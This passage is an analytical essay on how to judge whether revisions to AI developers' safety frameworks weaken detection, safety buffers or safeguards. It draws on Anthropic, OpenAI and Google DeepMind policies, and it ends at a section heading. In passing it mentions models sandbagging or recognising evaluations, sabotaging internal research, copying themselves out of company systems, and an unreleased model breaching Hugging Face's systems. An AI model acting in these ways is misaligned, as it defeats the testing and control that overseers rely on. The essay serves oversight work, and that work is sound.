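A clear threshold does help detection, because people applying an ambiguous one can choose the reading under which their model hasn't reached it. And if Anthropic's staff would have used the definition that is harder for a model to meet anyway, version 3.1 lost nothing. But outsiders can't know which reading the staff would have used, so a screener should compare the new wording with whichever reading of the old one a model would reach soonest. Otherwise a developer could write a vague threshold, take credit for the demanding interpretation,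 and adopt the lenient one when a model gets close. By that rule, the answer for the version 3.1 rewording is yes. The same comparison applies to the weapons threshold that Anthropic reworded in version 3.3.

The baseline year in a threshold's wording also matters. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Soon after the framework came out, thezvi pointed out that models would already have been very close to the threshold if OpenAI had counted from 2021. A developer could therefore raise the threshold by moving the baseline year forward, even if the rest of the definition stayed the same.

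Either of two conditions meets OpenAI's Critical threshold: a superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. thezvi calculates that at least three generations of models would go by before OpenAI could confirm the second condition. OpenAI calls that condition a lagging indicator and uses the research scientist as the early one. If a revision deleted the early indicator, the threshold would still look demanding, but OpenAI would discover months too late that it had been crossed.

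### Testing half as often

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework lengthened the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six. If a model is equally likely to acquire a capability at any time between two tests, and the next test finds it, the capability goes undetected for half the interval on average and the whole interval at worst. The change therefore raised the average from 1.5 months to 3 and the worst case from 3 months to 6. Large training runs were an exception, because a fourfold increase in effective compute triggered an earlier test.

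According to its changelog, Anthropic dropped its three-month testing schedule because it had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of comprehensive testing and better methods. If rushed tests miss more, a developer that tests less often but more thoroughly could still find dangerous capabilities sooner.

Suppose each test has a fixed chance of finding the capability, and a miss in one round doesn't affect the next. A missed capability stays hidden for another full interval, so the average time unseen is the interval divided by the chance of finding it, minus half the interval. With invented chances of success, this gives:

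| Interval between tests | Chance that each test finds the capability | Average time unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 4.5 months |
| 6 months | 50% | 9 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 4.5 months |
| 6 months | 90% | 3.7 months |
| 3 months | 80% | 2.3 months |
| 6 months | 100% | 3 months |

If rushed quarterly tests find the capability half the time, careful tests every six months must find it more than 80% of the time to detect it sooner on average. If quarterly tests find it more than two-thirds of the time, even perfect tests every six months are slower on average. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on its quarterly tests having been fairly poor.

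They may have been, and in a way that the table understates. The table treats each test as an independent chance of detection, but a team that doesn't know about a technique in March probably won't use it in June either. Some of Anthropic's evaluations lacked best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting, and repeating such a test every three months would have repeated the same mistake. Extra rounds do almost nothing about a persistent gap like this, but time to improve the method could close it, which is the strongest argument for the longer interval.

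However, version 2.0 also replaced a rule that Anthropic should use 1% of compute for elicitation with a general requirement to match the effort an adversary would probably make. The longer interval was certain, but better elicitation depended on how the teams used the extra time. A screener could have given Anthropic more credit if the new text had named the techniques testers must use.

Anthropic could also have kept a short check every three months and added a full round every six. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly separates automated tests, which every covered model undergoes, from "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to get dangerous behaviour out of a model) or laboratory studies. thezvi warns against relying on the automated tests alone when a model is anywhere near a threshold, which seems right, but running them between full rounds would catch at least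 some capabilities sooner.

### What prompts a test

A developer can test at calendar intervals, when effective compute has grown by a set amount, or when it is about to release a model. Anthropic and OpenAI both once used a compute threshold but have since dropped it.

| Framework | What prompts a round of tests or a report |
|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | At least every three months |
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements made after training |
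| Anthropic 3.1 (April 2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months, with a separate discussion for a significantly more capable public model or a newly covered internal one |
| OpenAI beta (December 2023) | More than a doubling of effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| OpenAI version 2 (April 2025) | A deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold not already covered by safeguards |

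The advantage of the compute trigger over a calendar is that it prompts tests sooner when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of ninefold growth a year, effective compute takes about seven and a half months to quadruple, so the six-month limit in version 2.0 would have prompted the test first. At 81-fold growth a year, effective compute quadruples in less than four months, so the compute trigger comes first. Under version 3.1, a developer growing at that faster rate could go six months between Risk Reports while its effective compute increased ninefold.

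Anthropic may well test more often than it reports. Version 3.1 also requires it to discuss risks whenever it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those already covered, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significant new risks. But Anthropic can't make these judgements well until it has tested the model, so the requirements don't replace a rule about when to test. A rule based on a rise in compute doesn't need a judgement about risk, although measuring the contribution of better algorithms is imprecise.

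OpenAI's switch from a compute trigger to a deployment trigger has a better rationale, because the new trigger also applies to a model that improved without much new training. It also covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, and major changes to existing models, such as letting customers fine-tune them (train them further on their own data).

OpenAI's 2025 revision is weakest on models still in development. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test before, during and after training, but the revision calls for testing during development only if OpenAI's own forecasts justify it. A model can do damage at that stage. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes how an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since strengthened its monitoring throughout development.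 A screener should have credited the revision for catching improvements that need little compute, and asked what would prompt a test of a model nobody planned to deploy.

### Weaker elicitation and more lenient judgement

A developer can keep the same tests on the same schedule and still make them less likely to detect a dangerous capability. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for the type of misuse under evaluation. In 2025 it promised to test with the strongest available settings and tools, and with a version of the model that rarely refuses. But it mentioned fine-tuning only as something to tailor to the access attackers would have, for instance if it released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Goldman and Kahn quote, called this a quiet reduction in the company's commitments,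 though he was happy overall to see the update.

According to the critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI never did the fine-tuning it had promised. Even so, the promise gave outsiders a specific standard for judging OpenAI's tests, and the revision removed that standard.

Models may also perform worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI calls this sandbagging, and proposes either finding a way around it or assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. More generally, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. The critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* replies that the tests are meant to establish an upper bound, which requires adding a safety buffer to the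 result. A revision weakens detection if it deletes a rule that uncertain results count against the model, even if the tests themselves improve.

Rules for judging results can also become more lenient. With version 2.0, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model is far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The new approach improves on the old one by putting the burden of proof on whoever says the model is safe. But a written case leaves more room for judgement than a pass mark, and the people judging it work for a company that wants to release the model.

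A few words in a framework can determine how early a developer acts on a possible danger. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for extreme caution with models that have reached Critical or "are forecasted to reach" it. In August 2026, when OpenAI only suspected that Astra was at that level, it paused a significant number of research workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Free Press Journal. If a revision had removed "are forecasted to reach", OpenAI could have continued that work under the framework until it confirmed that Astra was at Critical.

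### Questions for the screener

For each link, the screener needs a question and evidence that could answer it. Most of the evidence comes from applying the old and new rules to the same material.

| Link | Question | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Does the revision drop a capability, or move it to a list that requires no regular tests? | Records showing that the old tests told the developer nothing, or another check that runs before release |
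| Wording | Could any model reach the old threshold but not the new one? | People who didn't draft the revision apply both wordings to past models and invented cases |
| Timing | Could a capability go unseen for longer? | A replay of the last two years of models, with the date of each test under both schedules |
| Elicitation | Can testers meet the new rules with less effort? | Results from both methods on the same model, including one trained to hide a skill |
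| Judgement | Could a result that would have stopped a model under the old rules now let it through? | Past test results, with the models' names removed, judged under both sets of rules |

A yes to one of these doesn't always mean a yes to the detection question, which concerns the overall chance of detection. A longer interval might be acceptable if the same revision requires better elicitation and a comparison shows that the new tests find more. The improvement has to be in the framework's text, because a developer can abandon an unwritten practice without revising anything. It also has to apply to the same capability. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, it made AI self-improvement a tracked category of its own. That may help it notice a model that speeds up research, but it doesn't help reveal one that manipulates people.

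## Does the revision shrink the safety buffer?

Even good testing shows only what a model could do on the day of the test. The safety buffer covers what happens after that. Without one, a developer would act only when a test showed that a model had reached a capability threshold, which the model might have passed months earlier.

### Why developers act before the threshold

Developers can't test continuously. They train models in discrete sizes, and, as Anthropic explained in its first policy, testing a half-trained model takes effort and a serious evaluation probably requires fine-tuning.

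Models also become more capable after release, because people find better prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods. In 2025 Anthropic informally estimated that these improvements were worth a threefold increase in effective compute each year. At that rate, the improvements would use up a sixfold buffer in about 20 months without any new training run. A developer can retest and restrict a model that it still hosts, but not a stolen copy. Anthropic therefore left some headroom in its 2025 policy in case someone stole a model and improved it in the months after testing.

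Safeguards take time to build, too. In September 2023 Anthropic had already started on the security measures for its next level of safeguards, and it activated that level 20 months later, in May 2025. The measures may have been ready sooner, since Anthropic activated them when it thought a model might need them. But if 20 months is roughly right, a developer whose effective compute grows ninefold a year would need a buffer of about 39-fold to cover the time it takes to build them.

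Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model triggered the warning tests before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training until they were. The pause gave Anthropic time to build the safeguards, so the sixfold buffer only had to be wide enough for a test to catch the model before it reached dangerous capabilities. A developer that weakens its promise to pause therefore needs a wider buffer to get the same protection.

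### How frameworks state a buffer

Developers can express the distance in several ways, and each kind of buffer can shrink without anyone editing the framework.

| Stated in | Example | How it can shrink while the text stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy | Progress speeds up, so models cover the distance sooner |
| Calendar time | A warning at least six months before the threshold (hypothetical) | The developer's forecasts are too slow |
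| Test results | A checkpoint at software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours | Testers choose harder tasks or put in less effort |
| Words | A model must be "sufficiently far below" the threshold | The people who apply the words become more lenient |

A buffer stated in test results is the easiest to check. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic treated the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint as an early marker for the automation of AI research. By the time a model reached it, Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, its stronger security standard. It also promised to publish an update and start testing for the full threshold. Nobody knew how far the checkpoint was below that threshold, but an outsider with the tasks could have worked out whether a model had passed it.

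### The sixfold buffer, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic paired its sixfold buffer with a rule about when to test. It aimed to make its warning tests trip while a model still needed six times more effective compute to reach the threshold, and it promised to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

Suppose a model only just avoids tripping the tests, and its effective compute grows fourfold by the next round. It is then a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. Training can continue during testing as long as the testers finish before the model reaches the threshold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, they would have 2.2 months.

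The first policy also had a rule for a buffer that turned out too wide. If a model triggered a test and Anthropic concluded that the buffer was more than sixfold, it could write new tests, but it had to amend the policy with the board's approval before resuming training. Anthropic thus treated narrowing the buffer as a change to the policy, even when the old buffer had been needlessly cautious.

In its October 2024 self-review, Anthropic said it had relied on observation and rough predictions in the domain where it had not designed its tests around the buffer. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. Readers could not have known this during the policy's first year.

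Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in version 2.0, which it published with the self-review. By version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was "sufficiently far below" each threshold and make informal forecasts of how much its results would improve before the next round. If it could not show this, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. A footnote allowed but did not require the Responsible Scaling Officer to limit further training of a model "just barely below" a threshold to less than the usual fourfold increase.

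Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, from July 2026, contains no quantified buffer, and its changelog records none added or removed since version 3.0. Two of its thresholds are forward-looking, but neither specifies a safety margin. The threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling in the rate of AI progress and other conditions hold. The threshold for misaligned AI applies once it is plausible that a system could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic adds that it "may be sensible" to create earlier thresholds for automated research that are easier to measure and trigger milder safeguards.

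### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind (2024) took a different approach in its first framework. It promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to alert it before a model reached a critical capability level, its term for a capability threshold. The second version added a specific alert threshold for these evaluations.

The promise of notice adjusts to the speed of progress. If that speed doubles, Google DeepMind has to test more often to keep the promise, whereas a sixfold buffer would give half as much time. But the promise doesn't specify how much notice is enough, so a week might satisfy it.

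Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind continues to apply safeguards before models reach critical levels. An April 2026 update to their post introduced lower "tracked capability levels" to spot less extreme risks sooner. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger a proportionate assessment and mitigation process when a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical.

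Testers can check whether a model has reached a lower capability level without knowing how far away the next level is, which is an advantage over a buffer defined as a numerical distance. But the lower level works as a buffer only if reaching it requires the developer to act. A developer could also shrink the buffer by raising an alert threshold in its private test protocols without changing the public framework, which is one reason the baseline has to include those protocols.

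### Converting compute into months

A buffer in effective compute protects people only for as long as a model takes to cross it. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it grows by *g* to the power *t* over *t* years. Setting that equal to the buffer *b* gives:

months = 12 × ln(*b*) ÷ ln(*g*)

The table shows the formula's results for two estimates of annual growth, both as they stand and with the rate of progress doubled. Doubling the rate squares the annual growth, as in Anthropic's 81-fold example.

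| Growth in effective compute per year | Sixfold buffer lasts | Fourfold buffer lasts | Last factor of 1.5 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9.8 months | 7.6 months | 2.2 months |
| 35-fold | 6.0 months | 4.7 months | 1.4 months |
| 81-fold (9-fold, doubled rate) | 4.9 months | 3.8 months | 1.1 months |
| 1,225-fold (35-fold, doubled rate) | 3.0 months | 2.3 months | 0.7 months |

The ninefold rate is the illustration in Anthropic's current policy. The 35-fold rate is Anthropic's rough estimate of average growth from 2018 to 2024, the product of 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements after training. Both rates are averages, but growth is uneven. A developer that starts a much larger training run can cross most of a buffer in a few weeks.

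At 81-fold growth, both buffers run out before a six-month testing interval ends. A model just short of triggering the warning tests could pass the threshold about a month before the next round. Anthropic also wanted to finish testing and deciding within about a month. The last factor of 1.5 leaves ample time for that at ninefold growth, barely enough at 81-fold, and too little at 1,225-fold. To cover six months between tests plus a month of testing, a developer would need a 3.6-fold buffer at ninefold growth and a 13-fold buffer at 81-fold.

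Progress may soon reach the faster rates. Doubling the rate of progress is one of the two ways a developer can reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and second-hand reports from November 2026 suggest the company already treats that threshold as reached.

The buffer can therefore shrink while the sentence describing it stays the same. Faster progress doesn't require anyone to edit the framework, so nobody asks whether the buffer has shrunk. A developer could fix this by stating the buffer in both units, for instance as sixfold or nine months of growth, whichever is larger. If it later wanted to rely on the sixfold figure alone, it would have to revise the text, and the test would apply.

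A revision can also change the unit while keeping the number. In 2023 Anthropic defined effective compute to include improvements in fine-tuning. By 2025 it tracked those improvements by the calendar instead, because it couldn't measure them precisely. Both versions used a fourfold increase, so a screener who compared only the numbers would have found no change. On Anthropic's own growth estimates, a fourfold increase takes 4.7 months if effective compute includes improvements after training and 6.7 months if it doesn't. The real difference was probably smaller, because Anthropic had planned to track effective compute through measures such as a model's error on a test set, which would have missed some of the gains.

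### Comparing the old buffer with the new one

If both versions give a figure in the same unit, the comparison is simple and doesn't depend on how fast models improve. Cutting a buffer from sixfold to fourfold removes 23% of the time it lasts. How large a cut counts as minimal is a matter of judgement. A limit of a tenth of the time, borrowed from the US nuclear regulator's dose formula, would be a workable starting point. Under that limit, a cut from sixfold to fivefold would be slightly too large. There is a case for a stricter limit, since AI developers can't count on the spare margin that nuclear plants had.

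If a revision also moves the capability threshold, the screener has to measure both the old and new buffers from the old threshold. Otherwise a developer could appear to widen the buffer by raising the threshold and leaving the warning level alone. It would then act no sooner on the warning and apply the full safeguards later. In version 3.4, Anthropic specified that it would not treat its automated research threshold as crossed while overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it estimated that progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without advanced AI. If the earlier text is read as counting that case as a crossing, the revision raised the threshold.

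The comparison is harder when a developer replaces a number with a judgement. The screener should then use the smallest buffer the new wording permits, because the developer has promised no more than that. By this measure, version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework shrank the buffer. Under version 1.0, a model within a factor of six of the threshold was supposed to trip the tests, and Anthropic had to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Under version 2.2, a model just below the threshold could continue training, and any extra limit was left to one official's discretion.

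As with the detection question, a developer could support an answer of no by applying both rules to its past models. If the judgement-based rule would have required it to act at least as early as the other rule in every case, that would be good evidence that the buffer had not shrunk. The developer should still write a minimum buffer into the text.

Anthropic's record suggests that such a replay might have gone well in biology. Anthropic reports that when it could not tell whether its models had passed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. But without a reliable way to predict a buffer, it probably couldn't have established when tests built around a sixfold buffer would have been triggered. Without that half of the comparison, the answer on how much protection people actually had is "cannot tell".

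"Cannot tell" is also the right answer when a developer doesn't know how close its current model is to a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A developer in that position can't measure how far its model is from the threshold, so it can't show that a buffer defined in new wording is as wide as the old one.

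The revision goes to review whether the answer is "yes" or "cannot tell", but the screener should record which one applies. If the answer is "yes", reviewers need to decide whether the smaller buffer is acceptable. If it is "cannot tell", they should first ask whether the developer could make the missing comparison with reasonable effort.

### Whether an unmeasurable buffer gives false comfort

Developers have a serious argument against numerical buffers. Anthropic said it dropped the sixfold figure because it could not predict a buffer, and its explanation of version 3.0 adds evidence from biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, especially because more powerful models were available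 by the time such studies finished.

If a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, any figure for the distance to that threshold is a guess. Readers who see "sixfold" may trust a protection that nobody has measured, as they could have in 2023 and 2024. This is a convincing objection to the figure, but it doesn't show that a developer can do without a minimum buffer.

Uncertainty about a buffer is normally a reason to make it wider. Suppose a developer estimates its buffer at sixfold but could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The true buffer could be as small as twofold, which lasts 3.8 months at ninefold annual growth. To be reasonably sure of a sixfold buffer, the developer would have to aim for 18-fold, which would trigger safeguards, or a pause, long before most models needed them. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that higher levels of risk might call for tests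 after every doubling of effective compute or for a more conservative buffer, but a year later it removed the buffer figure.

Whether or not the sixfold figure was accurate, it also set a buffer larger than the fourfold testing interval, which was Anthropic's reason for thinking that training could safely continue during tests. Version 2.0 kept the fourfold interval but dropped the buffer.

Developers have better replacements than a more precise number. One is an earlier marker that testers can measure, such as the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. Another is the rule in version 2.2 that a model counts as having crossed a threshold unless Anthropic can show that it hasn't. Under that rule, a developer doesn't need to know the width of its buffer, because it has to act as soon as it can no longer show that the model is below the threshold. With worse evidence it has to act sooner, whereas a company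 relying on a number it can't check would act later.

The rule relied on the company to assess its own evidence, and a lenient company could keep finding that evidence sufficient. The rule still protected against some uncertainty, and version 3.4 doesn't include it. Anthropic must now publish its view of whether it has crossed each threshold, but it no longer has to presume that it has when it can't tell. A screener comparing version 3.4 with version 2.2 should therefore answer yes to the buffer question, although neither version contains a numerical buffer.

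## Does the revision reduce a required safeguard?

The safety buffer gives a developer time to put stronger safeguards in place. The safeguard question covers the safeguards the developer has promised to add. Any reduction in their strength, scope or certainty counts, so reviewers don't have to estimate how much risk a revision adds, but they must find every reduction, including those made by a few words in a footnote.

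Most of the examples below come from Anthropic, which keeps old versions of its framework online. It groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level has a security standard, which covers theft of a model's weights, and a deployment standard, which covers misuse. The ASL-2 security standard is meant to stop most opportunistic thieves. At ASL-3, Anthropic aims to be highly protected against more capable thieves, mainly criminals, terrorists and corporate spies.

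### Splitting a commitment into parts

A reader with a redline still has to work out whether a commitment became weaker. One way is to split the old and new wording into seven parts and compare them one at a time:

1. Actor: who has to act?
2. Force: how binding is the verb?
3. Action: what does the actor have to do?
4. Trigger: when does the duty begin?
5. Threats: which attackers or failures does it cover?
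6. Standard: how good does the result have to be?
7. Check: how would anyone find out whether the actor did it?

A weaker action or standard reduces a safeguard's strength, and a later trigger or a shorter list of threats reduces its scope. The other three parts determine how certain it is that the safeguard will exist. If a revision weakens any part, it reduces the safeguard, even if it strengthens another part.

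In 1995 the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed splitting rules in a similar way, by whom they apply to, whether they permit, require or forbid, what action they concern, under what conditions, and the penalty for breaking them. Safety frameworks rarely set a penalty for the developer, so the list above replaces the penalty with a check.

The verb needs the closest reading. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that protection against theft by states "is required" for a model that dramatically speeds up AI progress, but only that it expected to require the same protection for a model that substantially helps a state's weapons programme. In version 3.0, it said it would "strive to advance" its recommendations to the industry. These wordings run from strongest to weakest, and a revision that moves from one to a weaker one is a reduction, even if the rest of the sentence stays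 the same.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires the company to keep its practices in line with the safeguards its Risk Reports describe, or to track and report noteworthy changes. Because of the "or", Anthropic could weaken a safeguard, report the change and still comply, although it also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

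### The insider footnote in version 2.2

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard, which it described on its update page as a minor revision. The footnote concerns insiders who might steal model weights. The table compares the amended footnote with the earlier version in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025).

| Part | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 | Change |
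|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic | Anthropic | None |
| Force | "Will implement" | "Will implement" | None |
| Action | Robust controls on insider risk | Robust controls on insider risk | None |
| Trigger | A model needs ASL-3 security | A model needs ASL-3 security | None |
| Threats | Most insider risk, except from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Basic insider risk only; excludes sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state | Narrower |
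| Standard | High protection against most attempts at theft | High protection against most attempts at theft | None |
| Check | Internal report and audits | Internal report and audits | None |

Yes, the revision reduces a required safeguard by changing one part of the standard. Under the old wording, an insider fell outside the standard only if they were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. Under the new wording, either is enough. Anthropic also defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill. The standard therefore no longer covers the employees best placed to steal a model.

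A second, smaller change appears in the footnote's last sentence. Anthropic had promised to strengthen its insider protections as part of preparing for ASL-4, but changed this to preparing for higher security levels. This made the timing of that separate commitment slightly vaguer, and Anthropic's changelog doesn't mention the change.

Outsiders can't tell how many people the exclusion covers, because Anthropic didn't explain which systems process model weights. An employee who could request access but hasn't done so fits the definitions of both a basic and a sophisticated insider. Readers have also disagreed over whether "insiders" includes staff at the cloud companies that host the models. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", which suggests the term excludes cloud staff. A reviewer should still assume the most permissive reading of the new text, for the same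 reason as with a reworded threshold.

Some of the change was probably a clarification. Both versions excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, including by compromising an insider, so excluding every state-compromised insider removed little protection. The larger loss is protection against an employee with access who steals for money, or who works for criminals or a rival company. Anthropic still counts organised criminals and corporate spies among the attackers it must withstand.

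#### Eight days before first use

The amendment narrowed the requirement eight days before Anthropic first had to meet it. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time. Critics suspected that Anthropic could not have met the old standard and complained that outsiders had to take its compliance on trust.

The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic amended the footnote because it wasn't ready to meet the old standard. It may have met that standard with measures that were too expensive to keep up. If it wasn't ready, its own policy allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else, so it could have complied without the amendment.

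#### Anthropic's reason and the objections

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two thresholds that called for ASL-3 security. At the weapons threshold, it feared that large numbers of people would get access to a model without safeguards. It considered a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, more likely to cause that than theft, and it thought the few employees capable of theft didn't change the risk significantly. At the research threshold, it mostly feared that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which generally doesn't depend on anyone stealing the model.

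Critics replied that people may steal a model because it is commercially valuable, and that copies could then spread to others who would misuse it. A model able to replace a junior researcher could also help a careless or hostile thief build more powerful systems. ASL-3 security has to protect every model up to the next threshold, including ones far more capable than those that have just crossed into ASL-3. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so it is hard to be highly protected against them while leaving the employees with the most useful accounts out of the standard's scope.

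Anthropic's reason is fairly convincing for weapons, since a published jailbreak would reach far more people than one thief would. Its reason for the research threshold is less convincing. If theft hardly matters there, Anthropic had no need to require ASL-3 security at that threshold, yet it kept the requirement. Independent reviewers could have asked about this before the change took effect.

The answer to the safeguard question is still yes, despite these arguments. Anthropic may have been right that the change was minor in terms of risk, and a reviewer might have approved it in an afternoon. But a developer that could exempt its own minor reductions would have to judge their size, and the test is supposed to prevent the developer from making that judgement.

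### State-level security becomes a recommendation

Version 3.0, nine months later, made a much larger change. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress needed at least ASL-4 security, which would protect its weights from theft by states. GovAI equates this standard with Security Level 4 (SL4) on a scale from the research institute RAND, although version 2.2 did not mention a RAND level. In version 3.0, SL4 appears only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, where it remained in version 3.4.

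| Part | Requirement in version 2.2 | Recommendation in version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic | Any frontier developer; Anthropic won't commit to it alone | Weaker |
| Force | "Is required" | "Should" | Weaker |
| Action | Meet the ASL-4 security standard | Make a strong argument that theft or misuse won't make catastrophe significantly likelier | Harder to judge |
| Trigger | Two years of AI progress in one | Two years of AI progress in one | Roughly the same |
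| Threats | Theft by states | Theft and misuse by state-backed teams, malicious staff and the models themselves, but not theft by rivals bound by a credible safety regime | Mostly broader |
| Standard | ASL-4, not yet defined in detail | Roughly RAND SL4 | Clearer |
| Check | Internal report, with a published summary | Published Risk Report, with outside review in some cases | Stronger |

The three improvements don't make the result a draw, because a clearer standard and a longer list of threats protect nobody if no one has to act on them. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the mention of SL4 and the recommendation to guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Both improve the advice. At the same threshold, Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development and several other measures,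 but no particular level of protection against theft.

The change was smaller for weapons. Anthropic had only expected to require ASL-4 there, so its position moved from a forecast to a recommendation. Its own plan for models that help create novel weapons is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use.

The old requirement was conditional too. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. As GovAI explains, the company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The revision therefore changed the default that applies when nobody knows much about what rivals are doing.

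Anthropic cited RAND's view that SL5 is currently impossible and will probably require help from the national security community, to show how hard the higher levels would be to reach alone. But Anthropic had moved SL4, the level below, to its recommendations, and the quotation doesn't show that SL4 was out of reach. In version 2.2, Anthropic had called its required safeguards achievable with enough investment and advance planning. It may have learned otherwise in the next nine months, and a reviewer should have asked what it learned.

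### Whether a promised safeguard counts

GovAI notes in Anthropic's favour that version 3.0 lowered none of the protections already in place. It did withdraw a promise about future models, so the safeguard question has to specify whether such a promise counts as a required safeguard.

There are reasons to leave withdrawn promises out of the test. Anthropic had left ASL-4 largely undefined, so it is hard to say how much protection its promise would have provided. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. Developers may also make fewer promises if withdrawing one always triggers a review.

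The reasons to count it are stronger. A safety framework consists mostly of promises about models that don't exist yet. If only existing safeguards counted, a developer could delete each requirement shortly before it fell due and answer no to this question every time. Dropping the requirement for ASL-4 security before that security existed resembles a nuclear operator promising to install a second emergency pump before running its reactor at higher power, then dropping the promise as the date approached.

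The old requirement may have been close to applying, since Anthropic reportedly treated its threshold for AI-driven research as reached nine months after version 3.0. But it has reworded that threshold since version 2.2, so the old requirement might not have applied by then.

The vagueness of the old requirement is also a poor excuse for dropping it. In version 2.1, Anthropic kept a duty to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. But it dropped an earlier commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. If reviewers accepted that losing an undefined safeguard is no reduction, a developer could weaken its framework in two steps, first postponing the definition and then deleting the requirement because it was undefined. Reviewers should hold the developer to what the old text did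 establish, which here was protection against theft by states. Version 3.0 therefore does reduce a required safeguard. The record should note that this is a future safeguard, because reviewers may reasonably give its reduction less weight.

GovAI's point is also about practice, and the requirements for existing safeguards did change. Version 2.2 set out seven criteria for ASL-3 deployment and four for ASL-3 security. It included an expectation that roughly 5–10% of employees would work on security or related tasks, and a duty to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year. In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced these requirements with a promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The promise is stricter in one way, because Anthropic may not weaken its current protections even where the old criteria would have allowed it. But some of those protections are described only as "a number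 of noteworthy security controls", so outsiders have no list to check them against.

### Where the method works badly

The seven parts work better for a change to a footnote than for a document the developer has rewritten from scratch. Anthropic's changelog describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation. Its update page offers redlines for versions 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.3 but none for 3.0. A redline of 3.0 would have been little use, because it would have marked almost every line as new.

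For a rewrite, the reviewer needs an inventory from the developer that lists every commitment in the old version and where each one now appears, if anywhere, including in documents outside the framework. The reviewer then compares each matched pair part by part. If any commitment has no match, the answer to this section's question is yes. The inventory has to start from the old version because people reading a new document easily overlook what has been removed.

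An inventory would have caught a change in Anthropic's first rewrite of its policy, version 2.0 in October 2024. The critique *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* notes that the original policy was about "containment", which was supposed to cover both people stealing a model and a model copying itself out of the company's systems, while the new policy was only about security. It adds that the original hadn't really addressed self-copying at ASL-3, so the immediate loss was small.

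In the same rewrite, Anthropic removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. It reasoned, sensibly, that ASL-2 models weren't yet capable enough to be dangerous. But it listed the removal under a heading about clarifying its threat models, where a reader checking for reductions might miss it.

#### When "a strong argument" replaces a list

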